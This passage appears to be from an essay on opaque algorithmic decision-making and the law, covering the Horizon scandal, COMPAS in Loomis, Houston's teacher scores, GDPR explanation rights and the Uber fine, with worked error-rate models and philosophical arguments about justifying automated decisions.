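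When we compare different programs, opacity can be evidence of how accurate they are. If companies with poor products were more likely to keep them secret, secrecy would be a sign of a poor product. If only large neural networks read scans well, a program simple enough for people to follow would probably read them worse. But someone would have to measure the programs' accuracy to establish either pattern, and we could then use those measurements instead of guessing from opacity.

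Both sides' conclusions can be true. A parole board can trust a well-tested forecast, as a reliabilist would, but treat it as only one fact among others. The board then defers to the program about a fact but prohibits it from making the decision. The two sides conflict only when one infers that the system may decide because its forecast is good, or the other infers that the forecast is bad because it comes without reasons. Awe or aversion may make one of these inferences feel natural, but that doesn't make it valid.

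### An invented model of 1,000 decisions

Suppose a bank has to decide on 1,000 loan applications. Its program would make 50 mistakes and its loan officers 120, so using the program avoids 70 mistakes. Now suppose there may be a change in conditions, such as a recession in which people with apparently stable jobs lose them. After the change, the program would make 300 mistakes, while we assume for now that the loan officers would still make 120. If q is the chance of the change, the program's expected number of errors is

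50(1 − q) + 300q = 50 + 250q

This equals 120 when q = 70/250 = 0.28. If the chance of the change is above 28 per cent, prohibition has fewer expected errors.

| Chance of the change | Expected errors, program | Expected errors, loan officers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 120 |
| 10% | 75 | 120 |
| 28% | 120 | 120 |
| 50% | 175 | 120 |

A deferrer and a prohibitor could agree on every number in this model except q. Opacity makes q harder to estimate, but it doesn't necessarily make q high. If the bank knew that its program relied heavily on job stability, it could foresee that a recession would cause trouble. Without that knowledge, it has to guess which events would cause trouble as well as how likely they are.

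The 28 per cent threshold also depends on assumptions that favour prohibition. A recession would probably confuse loan officers too, and if their errors rose to 200, the threshold would be 41 per cent. The threshold would also be higher if the bank noticed the problem early. Suppose it checks the program's results as they come in, finds the problem after 200 applications and gives the other 800 to its loan officers, who still make mistakes in 12 per cent of cases. The errors after a change would then total 60 + 96 = 156 instead of 300, and the threshold would be 66 per cent. But loans take months or years to go bad, so a bank would seldom find out this quickly.

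Explanations could help in a different way, by letting reviewers catch the program's mistakes. Suppose that in ordinary conditions, reviewers who see explanations correct 60 per cent of the program's 50 errors and wrongly reverse 1 per cent of its 950 correct decisions. Then 20 of the original errors remain and the reviewers add 9.5 new ones:

50 × 0.4 + 950 × 0.01 = 29.5

This is better than either the program or the loan officers alone. But the result depends heavily on the second percentage, because there are nineteen times as many correct decisions to spoil as errors to fix. If the reviewers wrongly reversed 5 per cent of the correct decisions, the total would be 67.5, which is worse than using the program without review. The break-even point is about 3.2 per cent. The experiments on explanations give little reason to assume reviewers can tell good outputs from bad ones this well, so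 a bank would have to measure both percentages.

The model gives every mistake equal weight, which is often wrong. Suppose the 1,000 decisions are about detention before trial, and we regard jailing someone who would have caused no harm as five times as bad as releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime. If the program's 50 errors are 40 wrongful detentions and 10 wrongful releases, and the judges' 120 errors are 20 wrongful detentions and 100 wrongful releases, the weighted totals are 40 × 5 + 10 = 210 for the program and 20 × 5 + 100 = 200 for the judges. By this weighting, the judges do slightly less harm despite making more than twice as many mistakes, but someone who thought the two kinds of mistake equally bad would prefer the program.

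The model also describes only one institution, so it leaves out the harm to good applicants whom every bank refuses because all the banks use the same program. A change in conditions would add to this harm by disrupting the program at every bank at once.

Finally, duties to people may not depend on error rates. A bank that gives a refused applicant no reasons may wrong that applicant even if the refusal was correct, yet the model counts such a refusal as one of the 950 successes. We could try adding a penalty for each person who doesn't receive reasons, but someone who believes people have a right to reasons would object that no level of accuracy releases the bank from its duty to give them.

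### The presumption that the computer is right

Courts often have to reach a verdict when nobody can say whether a machine was right. They use defaults, which are rules about what to assume when the evidence doesn't settle a question. A party that bears the burden of proof on a question loses on it unless it produces enough evidence. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court treats something as true until someone gives it reason for doubt. The law of England and Wales has used opposite defaults for computers at different times.

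Before 2000, computer evidence had to meet the conditions in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), whoever relied on a computer's document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law, recommended repealing the section without a replacement. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly at the relevant time. If a party can show that it may not have been, whoever relies on the evidence must prove that it was.

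The Post Office used this default against sub-postmasters, who ran its local branches. Its accounting system, Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, showed shortfalls in their accounts that were often caused by software faults. The Post Office treated the shortfalls as real and prosecuted the sub-postmasters. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the Post Office won more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. It never had to prove that Horizon was reliable, and it didn't tell defendants about known bugs that they could not have seen themselves. The article adds that the Post Office had argued for the change in the law when the Law Commission consulted on it.

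The defendants could say that the figures were wrong, but the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the system containing the evidence that would have shown why. As Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* puts it, the burden fell on "the party without access to the system". The presumption therefore worked like the argument for deference, except that nobody had to establish the most important premise, that Horizon had a good record. The defendants' inability to find the fault also counted in Horizon's favour.

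In 2019, sub-postmasters who had sued the Post Office as a group won a judgment establishing that the system was unreliable. Courts later began to overturn convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash most of those that remained.

The presumption's share of the blame is open to dispute. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the miscarriages of justice came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. That is partly right, since under section 69 a witness who knew nothing of the bugs could have sworn in good faith that Horizon was working. But the prosecution would have had to call such a witness, and the defence could then have asked the witness about error reports. The ministry also accepts that a different rule could better equip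 defendants to question computer evidence.

According to Solicitors Journal, Paul Marshall, a barrister who acted for many of the sub-postmasters, traces the mistake to the Law Commission's false assumptions that operators can see most computer errors and that most errors come from what operators type in. If both were true, the presumption would be reasonable, because the operator would be well placed to notice a fault and explain it. With Horizon, the operator was the defendant, who saw only an unexplained shortfall.

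### The attempt at reform

Bringing section 69 back as it was would pose a practical problem. The Ministry of Justice points out that it could now cover text messages, emails and social media posts, and that computer evidence is common in cases such as driving offences, which courts handle in large numbers. In January 2025, the ministry proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, like Horizon's accounts, and leaving out evidence that a device merely records, such as photographs and breathalyser readouts. But a breathalyser doesn't merely record, because it has to calculate an alcohol level from a breath sample. If the authorities test each model before the police use it, that testing may still justify a lighter rule for breathalysers.

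In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, proposed amending the Victims and Courts Bill to reinstate section 69, arguing that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some criminal cases (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). She withdrew that amendment and proposed a more flexible one in March. It would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

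This seems a better default than either earlier one, since the prosecution would have to prove that a computer worked, but only if there was a real dispute about it. Much would depend on what courts regarded as a reasonable challenge. A sub-postmaster might have been able to say only that she had counted the money and the figure on the screen was wrong. Hansard reports that in the March debate Baroness Kidron asked how people could make their case against a glitch without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

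Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House that other countries are stricter. According to a letter from the minister, French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and German courts rely on a system's output only if the system has met formal test protocols. Hansard records his impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases, rather than through the bill. Chakrabarti withdrew her second amendment too, saying that much would depend on the details of the rules and of guidance for prosecutors. The bill had become law by May (UK Parliament, 2026).

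Progress on the rules is hard to see. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 20th March, 2026* (2026) and *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) contain no item on computer evidence. The committee has other meetings, so this doesn't show that the government has dropped the idea. In June, the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. The presumption about computers is also common law. If the same limit applies, new rules could make prosecutors disclose more about a system and give defendants time to challenge it, but they could not remove the presumption.

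Lord Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office is opposing the first appeal over Capture, Horizon's predecessor, an accounting program that ran from floppy disks. The convicted woman is dead, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

### A secret score with warnings

American courts have faced a similar problem with scores that try to predict or measure what people do. In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and gave him six years in prison.

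Stanford Rewired's *Here's How to Build Trust in Algorithms* compares Loomis to Kafka's Josef K. and says that the length of his sentence was largely based on the algorithm. The comparison is loose, because Loomis knew the charges and admitted them. The judge later said that COMPAS had only supported his other reasons and that he would have imposed the same sentence without it, though judges may not be able to know this about themselves.

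Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure. The company behind COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not check how it weighed the facts about him. He also objected that the score considered his sex and judged him by what groups of people had done. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge. It reasoned that he could check the accuracy of the information behind the score, which came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire. Loomis could therefore have found a mistake such as a stranger's defaults in a credit file, but he still could not test whether the program gave the right weight to correct information.

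The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also include warnings, for example that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest COMPAS classifies too many minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody had yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population.

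A judge who is warned that a tool may be unreliable still doesn't know how far to discount its score. If the score is too high by an unknown amount, a cautious judge can ignore it or guess at a correction. The restrictions are more useful but hard to enforce. A judge who relied heavily on a score could sincerely list the defendant's record and the seriousness of the crime as independent reasons, and nobody could easily show that the sentence would have been shorter without the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

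So the court admitted the score as one consideration, without fully deferring to it or prohibiting it, and left the burden of proof with the defendant. It held, for example, that Loomis had not shown that the sentencing judge actually relied on sex as a factor. A defendant who wants a new sentence because of inaccurate information likewise has to show that the information was inaccurate, which is very difficult when the calculation is secret.

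### Teachers who could not check their scores

The Houston school district rated teachers with a program called EVAAS, which estimated how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress by comparing the pupils' test results with predicted results. The district used low scores as a reason to end teachers' contracts. SAS, which owned the program, kept its code secret even from the district, and the district did not check the scores itself. When the teachers' union sued, its expert could not reproduce the scores from the information he received.

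In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged this practice in federal court, arguing in part that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to have any rational connection with the district's aims. The court rejected that claim because American law requires only a loose rational connection, which allows a public employer to use an imprecise measure.

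The court did, however, allow the claim about unfair procedure to go to trial. Under earlier rulings, a public employer that dismisses a teacher with a protected job must give the reason in enough detail for the teacher to show that it is mistaken. A teacher who could not recalculate a score could not show a data-entry error or a bug in the code. The district had also warned teachers that correcting one person's data would require rerunning the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's score.

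The teachers did not have to prove that any score was wrong to get this far. They argued that people must be able to challenge the reasons for their dismissal, and this argument would have been just as strong if EVAAS had been more accurate than any head teacher. But the court did not finally decide whether the district had violated anybody's rights, because the parties settled in October 2017. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the teachers could not verify them.

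The court also dealt sensibly with SAS's trade secret by not ordering the company to publish its code. It said that if a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the agency's policy and leave the secret alone. SAS can keep its product confidential, but the public employer then can't use it to dismiss people.

### Secrecy and the burden of proof

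Secrecy caused much of the opacity in all three cases. Horizon was ordinary, human-written accounting software, and its known bugs were in records the defence could have read. COMPAS turned a questionnaire and a criminal record into a score, and a defence expert with the formula could have repeated the calculation. The Houston scores were harder to check because each teacher's score depended on data about many others, but an expert with the code and data could have rerun the program and looked for mistakes. In the March debate, as Hansard records, Baroness Hamwee asked how people would feel if they went to prison on evidence that "could not be explained". In the Horizon cases, people at the Post Office and Fujitsu could have explained much of that evidence.

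Such secrecy is still common, and Lazar notes that the DNA-matching programs widely used in criminal courts are secret too. It also matters for the arguments at the start of this section, because "we cannot explain this output" is not a neutral premise when "we" includes the party hiding the explanation. A prosecutor who withholds a system's error reports can't fairly argue that the defendant has no grounds for doubting it.

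| | What outsiders could not see | Who had to show what |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Known bugs and error records | The defendant had to produce evidence of a fault before the Post Office had to prove that the system worked |
| *Loomis* | How the program weighed the facts | The defendant had to show that the sentence rested on inaccurate information or an improper factor |
| Houston | The program's code and the other data behind each score | The teachers had to show that the procedure was unfair, but not that their scores were wrong |

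The burden of proof should generally fall on whoever can examine the system. Fujitsu could search its records for a bug, but a sub-postmaster could not. If Fujitsu or the Post Office fails to look, any remaining doubt should count against it. This default also gives institutions a reason to test systems before they rely on them. The cost of proof is a fair objection where disputes are rare and the stakes are low, so it makes sense to exempt evidence that nobody challenges.

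The prosecution could disclose every weight in a trained neural network and still be unable to say why the network matched a suspect to a photograph. Putting the burden on the prosecution would not yield an explanation, but it could lead the prosecution to produce error rates for similar photographs, and the defence could run its own tests. If those tests could not show that the match was reliable, the court could exclude it without ruling on opaque systems in general.

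Opaque systems may also affect defendants earlier, when prosecutors decide what to disclose. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* describes government plans to modernise disclosure in England and Wales, where AI tools can already search millions of documents for material that might help the defence. Many details of these tools are trade secrets that even the prosecutors using them may not know. A document that could clear someone may look innocuous, and if a program ranks it as irrelevant, the defendant may never learn that it exists. A disclosure tool's mistake could therefore deprive a sub-postmaster of the evidence needed to challenge another opaque system.

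## Do legal rights to an explanation secure a justification?

Defendants can challenge a computer's evidence in court, but most people who lose a loan or a job because of a program never go to court. Legislators have tried to help these people by requiring institutions to explain automated decisions to them. In the European Union, these duties come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018.

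Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

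Article 15(1)(h) also lets people ask the organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The answer came from the case of an Austrian woman whom the courts call CK. A phone company refused her a mobile contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating firm, found her not creditworthy. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), describes how hard it was for her to find out why.

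The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 a federal court ruled that this information was not enough. CK then asked Vienna's city council to enforce the ruling. The council refused, saying that the firm had done its duty, though the firm had told her nothing new since the ruling.

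CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked an expert what the firm should have told her. The expert's list consisted of her personal data, the formula for the score, the value the firm had given her for each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check its answer.

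CK had good reason to want to check, because the information she received, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good. That information can hardly have described the calculation that lost her the contract.

The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much the GDPR required. The CJEU held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The organisation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. In effect, this requires faithfulness, since a sensible account of some other calculation wouldn't be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it had described to CK, it had to explain the difference.

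The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, so the expert's formula would not have been enough. It added that an organisation can't avoid the duty to explain by pointing out how complex its system is.

Read strictly, this might rule out neural networks for such decisions, because nobody can yet fully explain what they do with a person's data. But the CJEU also suggested a much easier way to comply. The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A company can produce one for any program it can run. To take an invented example, suppose the firm had told CK that she would have passed if she had been ten years older or had lived in another district. She could then object that her age and address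 had counted against her, but she still wouldn't know why being older should make it easier to get a phone.

The two parts of the ruling are in some tension. The judgment requires an explanation that lets people understand which of their data the organisation used, but a counterfactual can be true without describing the procedure that the program applied, and it may leave out data that also mattered. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand how the organisation used their data. That requirement is more demanding, but the press release is not binding.

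CK can't check the plain explanation that suits her, because that would require the formula and perhaps other people's scores. Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU also ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. An official who has seen the formula can compare it with what the company told the applicant. Loomis, the American defendant who could not examine his COMPAS score, had no official to do this for him.

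The ruling gives people a right to an account of how the decision came about. It does less to secure epistemic justification. A different part of Article 15 helps with that by letting people see the data an organisation holds on them, and they can then have errors corrected. An applicant whose file wrongly includes a stranger's defaults could use that right without any explanation of the program. But neither right obliges the company to show that people with CK's score often fail to pay their phone bills, or that a risk of losing 10 euros a month is a good enough reason to refuse someone a phone.

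### When a score counts as a decision

The phone company, not Dun & Bradstreet, refused CK the contract, so a rating firm could say that it merely supplies information. SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency, made that argument after a bank refused someone a loan based on its score. In its 2023 judgment on the case, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into or end a contract, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Otherwise the applicant could get no explanation from either company, because the bank wouldn't know how the score was calculated and the agency, which did know, wouldn't have to explain it.

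The judgment also prevents a bank from escaping Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the score implies, but the court did not specify how much independence is enough. A bank whose loan officers depart from the score in 3 of 1,000 cases clearly draws strongly on it, while one whose officers depart from it in 300 may not. The people refused in the other 700 cases could then lose the right to an explanation, even though the score was a large part of the reason for their refusal. The rule therefore rewards banks for involving people in decisions but leaves some applicants knowing less about the program than before.

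### What the Uber fine turned on

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automated decisions about its drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

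The Dutch authority found that Uber had breached Article 22 by making fully automated decisions and Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about them. The Article 22 finding was based on the "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which worked on the case. The Dutch authority did not need to show that any deactivation was a mistake. A driver who had taken long detours to raise fares had the same right to human involvement as one who had driven around a closed road.

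Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's claims that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions, which were a large part of the case. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber says it had ended the practices by 2022.

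Suppose the courts uphold the fine. Uber could have complied with Article 22 by having an employee look at each case before deactivating the account. The employee would have caught some errors, but could have agreed with the software every time the ratings really were low. Neither breach concerns whether customers' ratings are a fair measure of a driver, given that customers may be prejudiced or annoyed about the traffic. The fine also doesn't compensate anybody. Reuters reports that PersonalData.io, which helped the drivers, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

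To make human intervention more than a formality, the Dutch authority argued in a 2025 draft that people who review decisions must have real power to overrule a program and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). In April 2026, the authority published draft guidance on the right to an explanation, which covers the difference between general and specific explanations. But in a survey described in PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026), nearly two in five respondents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

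PPC Land reports that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The new text, still a proposal in August 2026, would make clear that an organisation can do so even when a human could have made the decision. If it becomes law, organisations will find it easier to argue that a contract makes automation necessary, so the case against a company like Uber would depend more on what it told people and how it let them object.

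### Newer duties in Europe

The GDPR's rights apply only when no human plays a real part in the decision. Two newer laws remove this condition for some decisions. From 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive covers any assessment of a borrower that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and have the lender review the assessment and the decision. CK would still have to rely on the GDPR, because an ordinary phone contract is not a loan.

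The directive comes closer than the GDPR to requiring a justification, because other parts of Article 18 set standards for the assessment. Lenders must base it on relevant and accurate information about the borrower's finances, and may not use data from social networks or sensitive data such as health records. A borrower who asks for a review can therefore argue that the lender broke one of these rules. But the directive doesn't give anyone a right to a loan, or require a lender to justify its threshold for approval to the person it refuses.

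Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a similar right. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that an organisation bases on certain high-risk systems, including most systems for scoring individuals' credit and many for hiring and managing workers. People who believe such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it.

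In Article 86, "the main elements of the decision" could include what people did. Suppose a program ranks a job applicant fortieth and the recruiter interviews only the top ten. An explanation limited to the program would cover only the reasons for the ranking, while a complete one would also include the recruiter's cut-off. The applicant could then ask why the cut-off was ten. But Article 86 does not itself give the applicant a right to a review, so the recruiter can explain the cut-off without changing it.

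It is unclear when people can start to use this right. The AI Act originally set the date as 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law, the Omnibus, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a later chapter on remedies, not in the chapter on high-risk systems, which suggests that its date did not move. But the article protects people only from high-risk systems, so a company could argue that it has no effect until the rules on those systems apply.

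Tajouri and colleagues point out that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act defines "explanation" or explicitly requires a justification. They find this odd in the AI Act, which relies on the idea of accountability. They cite a report for the European Parliament in which accountability means an obligation to justify decisions, with possible sanctions if the justifications are inadequate.

### Britain and the United States

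The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company can generally automate a significant decision if it has a legitimate interest in doing so, without needing a contract, a specific law or the person's consent. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) notes that this is lawful only with safeguards, such as telling people about the decisions and letting them contest them before a human, and that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal in the UK. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data. In April 2026 the UK's data protection regulator was consulting on new guidance, according to Osborne Clarke's *Data law* (2026).

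The British approach shifts the emphasis from preventing automated decisions to correcting them. If a program suspends a driver on Monday, the driver may successfully challenge the suspension on Friday but will still have lost a week's income. For a rejected credit card application, a later review might work just as well as preventing the automated decision.

American credit law is older and applies whether or not a decision is automated. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must provide an adverse-action notice that states its specific reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. The Act's implementing regulation requires the principal reasons, and a lender can't merely say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that relied on a credit report to tell applicants how to get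 a free copy and dispute errors. Congress wrote the duty to give reasons into the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the 1970s, so regulators can't abolish it by changing their guidance about algorithms.

A notice might list "recent defaults" and "income insufficient for the amount of credit requested". This short list would help the applicant whose record includes a stranger's defaults find the mistake quickly. But if the program is opaque, the lender has to use an attribution method to choose the principal reasons, and different methods can give different results. The lender also presents the listed items as "reasons", even though they may be only the inputs that raised the score most.

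| Duty | When it applies | What the person can learn | What the person can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Significant decisions without human involvement, including scores on which another company draws strongly | How the organisation used their data to reach the result | Obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Assessments of borrowers that involve automated processing | How the assessment worked and affected the decision | Give their view and have the lender review the assessment and the decision |
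| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on certain high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Nothing further under this article |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Give their view, obtain human intervention and contest the decision |
| US adverse-action notices | Refusals of credit, however the lender decides | The principal reasons | Dispute errors in the credit report |

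The applicant with a score of 0.8 could use most of these duties to learn that two defaults weighed heavily, and some to have a person review the decision. None would require the bank to show the applicant that about eighty in every hundred people with that score fail to repay, or to explain why it refuses people who score above 0.5.

Legislators have a reason for stopping short of a general duty to justify decisions. In most private dealings, people may refuse without a good reason. A phone company that turned customers away by tossing a coin would be foolish but might not break the law. A duty to justify needs a standard for which reasons are good enough, and discrimination law supplies one. In the EU and the UK, an employer or lender whose rule puts women, for example, at a particular disadvantage generally has to show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. This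 duty to justify also covers opaque programs, but the person affected first has to find evidence of the disadvantage, which a single refused applicant rarely has.

### Justifying the program instead of the output

In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) argue that explanations of individual decisions do not justify them. A counterfactual shows which features mattered but presupposes that those features ought to matter. It can also mislead people about fairness. A program that isn't given an applicant's race can still discriminate by postcode, and no counterfactual will mention race. Conversely, a counterfactual might show that an applicant of another race would have received a different result, when the developers included race to make the program's error rates equal across groups. Discrimination by postcode and equal error rates can be detected only across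 many decisions.

Loi and colleagues therefore want organisations to publish the design of a program. This means disclosing its goal, whom the goal benefits, how the developers turned the goal into something a computer can measure, and evidence of how well the program achieves it. Organisations can do this without tracing the computation inside a neural network, because people made all of these choices.

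What a program predicts is easy to overlook and often the most revealing thing to examine. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The goal was to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but the program predicted how much their care would cost. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. A faithful explanation of one patient's score could have listed every factor that raised the predicted cost without revealing that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

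The same could happen with the loan. Suppose the developers count anyone who was ever 90 days late with a payment as having defaulted. Someone who fell behind during a hospital stay and later repaid everything then counts as having defaulted, and a score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance of being 90 days late, not of never repaying. An applicant who learned this could dispute the meaning of the score without knowing anything about SHAP.

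Loi and colleagues argue that if a program pursues a justifiable goal, achieves it to a justifiable degree and is applied consistently, all its decisions are justified, including those based on incorrect predictions. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a fair procedure can make its results fair. For example, a good student who has a bad day may fail an exam, and the result can stand if the exam was fair and everyone sat it under the same conditions.

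This seems right for errors that no reasonable procedure could avoid. But if the examiner marked somebody else's paper by mistake, the fairness of the exam wouldn't justify the result. The stranger's defaults in the credit file are the same kind of mistake, and the applicant needs access to their own data to find it. Publishing a program's design can therefore add to the rights in the GDPR but can't replace them.

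An appeal to legality may not satisfy the people affected either. Loi and colleagues ask what an impartial public could accept, while Tajouri and colleagues ask what the recipient could accept. The rejected applicants on Parcoursup were not satisfied by such an appeal, and Tajouri and colleagues describe a similar problem at an imaginary bank. The bank refuses a loan because the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is above 45 per cent, citing its credit policy and a national regulation. When the applicant replies that a new permanent job has raised their income, the bank answers that it must apply the same standard to everybody.

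Tajouri and colleagues use this exchange to illustrate justification by appeal to norms, but the bank's last answer is poor, because the bank's own rule favours the applicant if the new salary brings the ratio below 45 per cent. In another of their examples, an applicant says that illness caused the defaults and that they have since paid every debt on time. The system replies that the general rule may not fit and offers a review. A duty to justify would have to include a duty to answer such objections. Otherwise a bank could meet it by reciting a rule, even one that fitted the case badly.

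### Justifications written after the fact

A more radical proposal is to require justifications of individual decisions and stop asking for explanations. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that we can trust a program that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. They imagine a program that allocates donated organs by perfectly transparent rules, which are fair except that they lower the chances of patients who drive a red sports car. People who understood this program would trust it less. According to Babic and colleagues, these people need an acceptable ethical justification for how the program distributes benefits and harms.

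Babic and colleagues compare the task to that of an appeal judge, who checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound, without investigating what really moved the trial judge. Someone could likewise assess the reasons for a program's output without knowing how the program produced it. They leave open whether a machine should ever write those reasons. Some philosophers think it could, and imagine a second program, trained on ethics and on the subject in question, that writes an argument for whatever the first program recommends.

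One objection is that this argument would be a rationalisation, because the second program would generate arguments for wrong outputs as readily as for right ones. Defenders can answer that an argument's soundness, like a proof's, does not depend on its origin, and that a bad argument gives readers a chance to notice that the output is wrong. They add that a written justification is meant to accompany a reliable program, not to make up for an unreliable one.

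Whether readers benefit depends on how often wrong outputs come with convincing arguments. Suppose a program is right in 80 of 100 decisions, and readers find the argument convincing for 95 per cent of the right decisions. If they also find it convincing for 90 per cent of the wrong ones, then 76 right and 18 wrong decisions come with a convincing argument. The probability that such a decision is right is

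76 / (76 + 18) ≈ 0.81

This is hardly better than the 0.80 they started with. If only 30 per cent of the wrong decisions came with a convincing argument, the figure would be 76 / (76 + 6) ≈ 0.93. Language models write fluently about almost anything, so the first case is a real danger. As a precaution, the second program could also argue for the opposite decision. If readers find both arguments equally convincing, neither should change their minds.

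A mathematical proof is also easier to check than an argument about a loan. A proof is complete, but an argument for refusing a loan can be true in every statement and still omit the fact that should have decided the case. The losing side can help the appeal judge by pointing out what the trial judge ignored. A loan applicant can do the same only with access to the file and some idea of what information the program used.

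The real cause of a decision matters even when the decision has a good justification. Suppose a bank's program marks applicants down for their ethnicity, and a second program justifies one refusal by citing the applicant's low income. A fair lender might have refused this applicant too. But the bank is still treating people worse because of their ethnicity, and it may refuse the next applicant for that reason despite a good income. Courts applying discrimination law examine whether the stated reason was the real one in order to catch such treatment, so a duty to justify would have to supplement the duty to explain.

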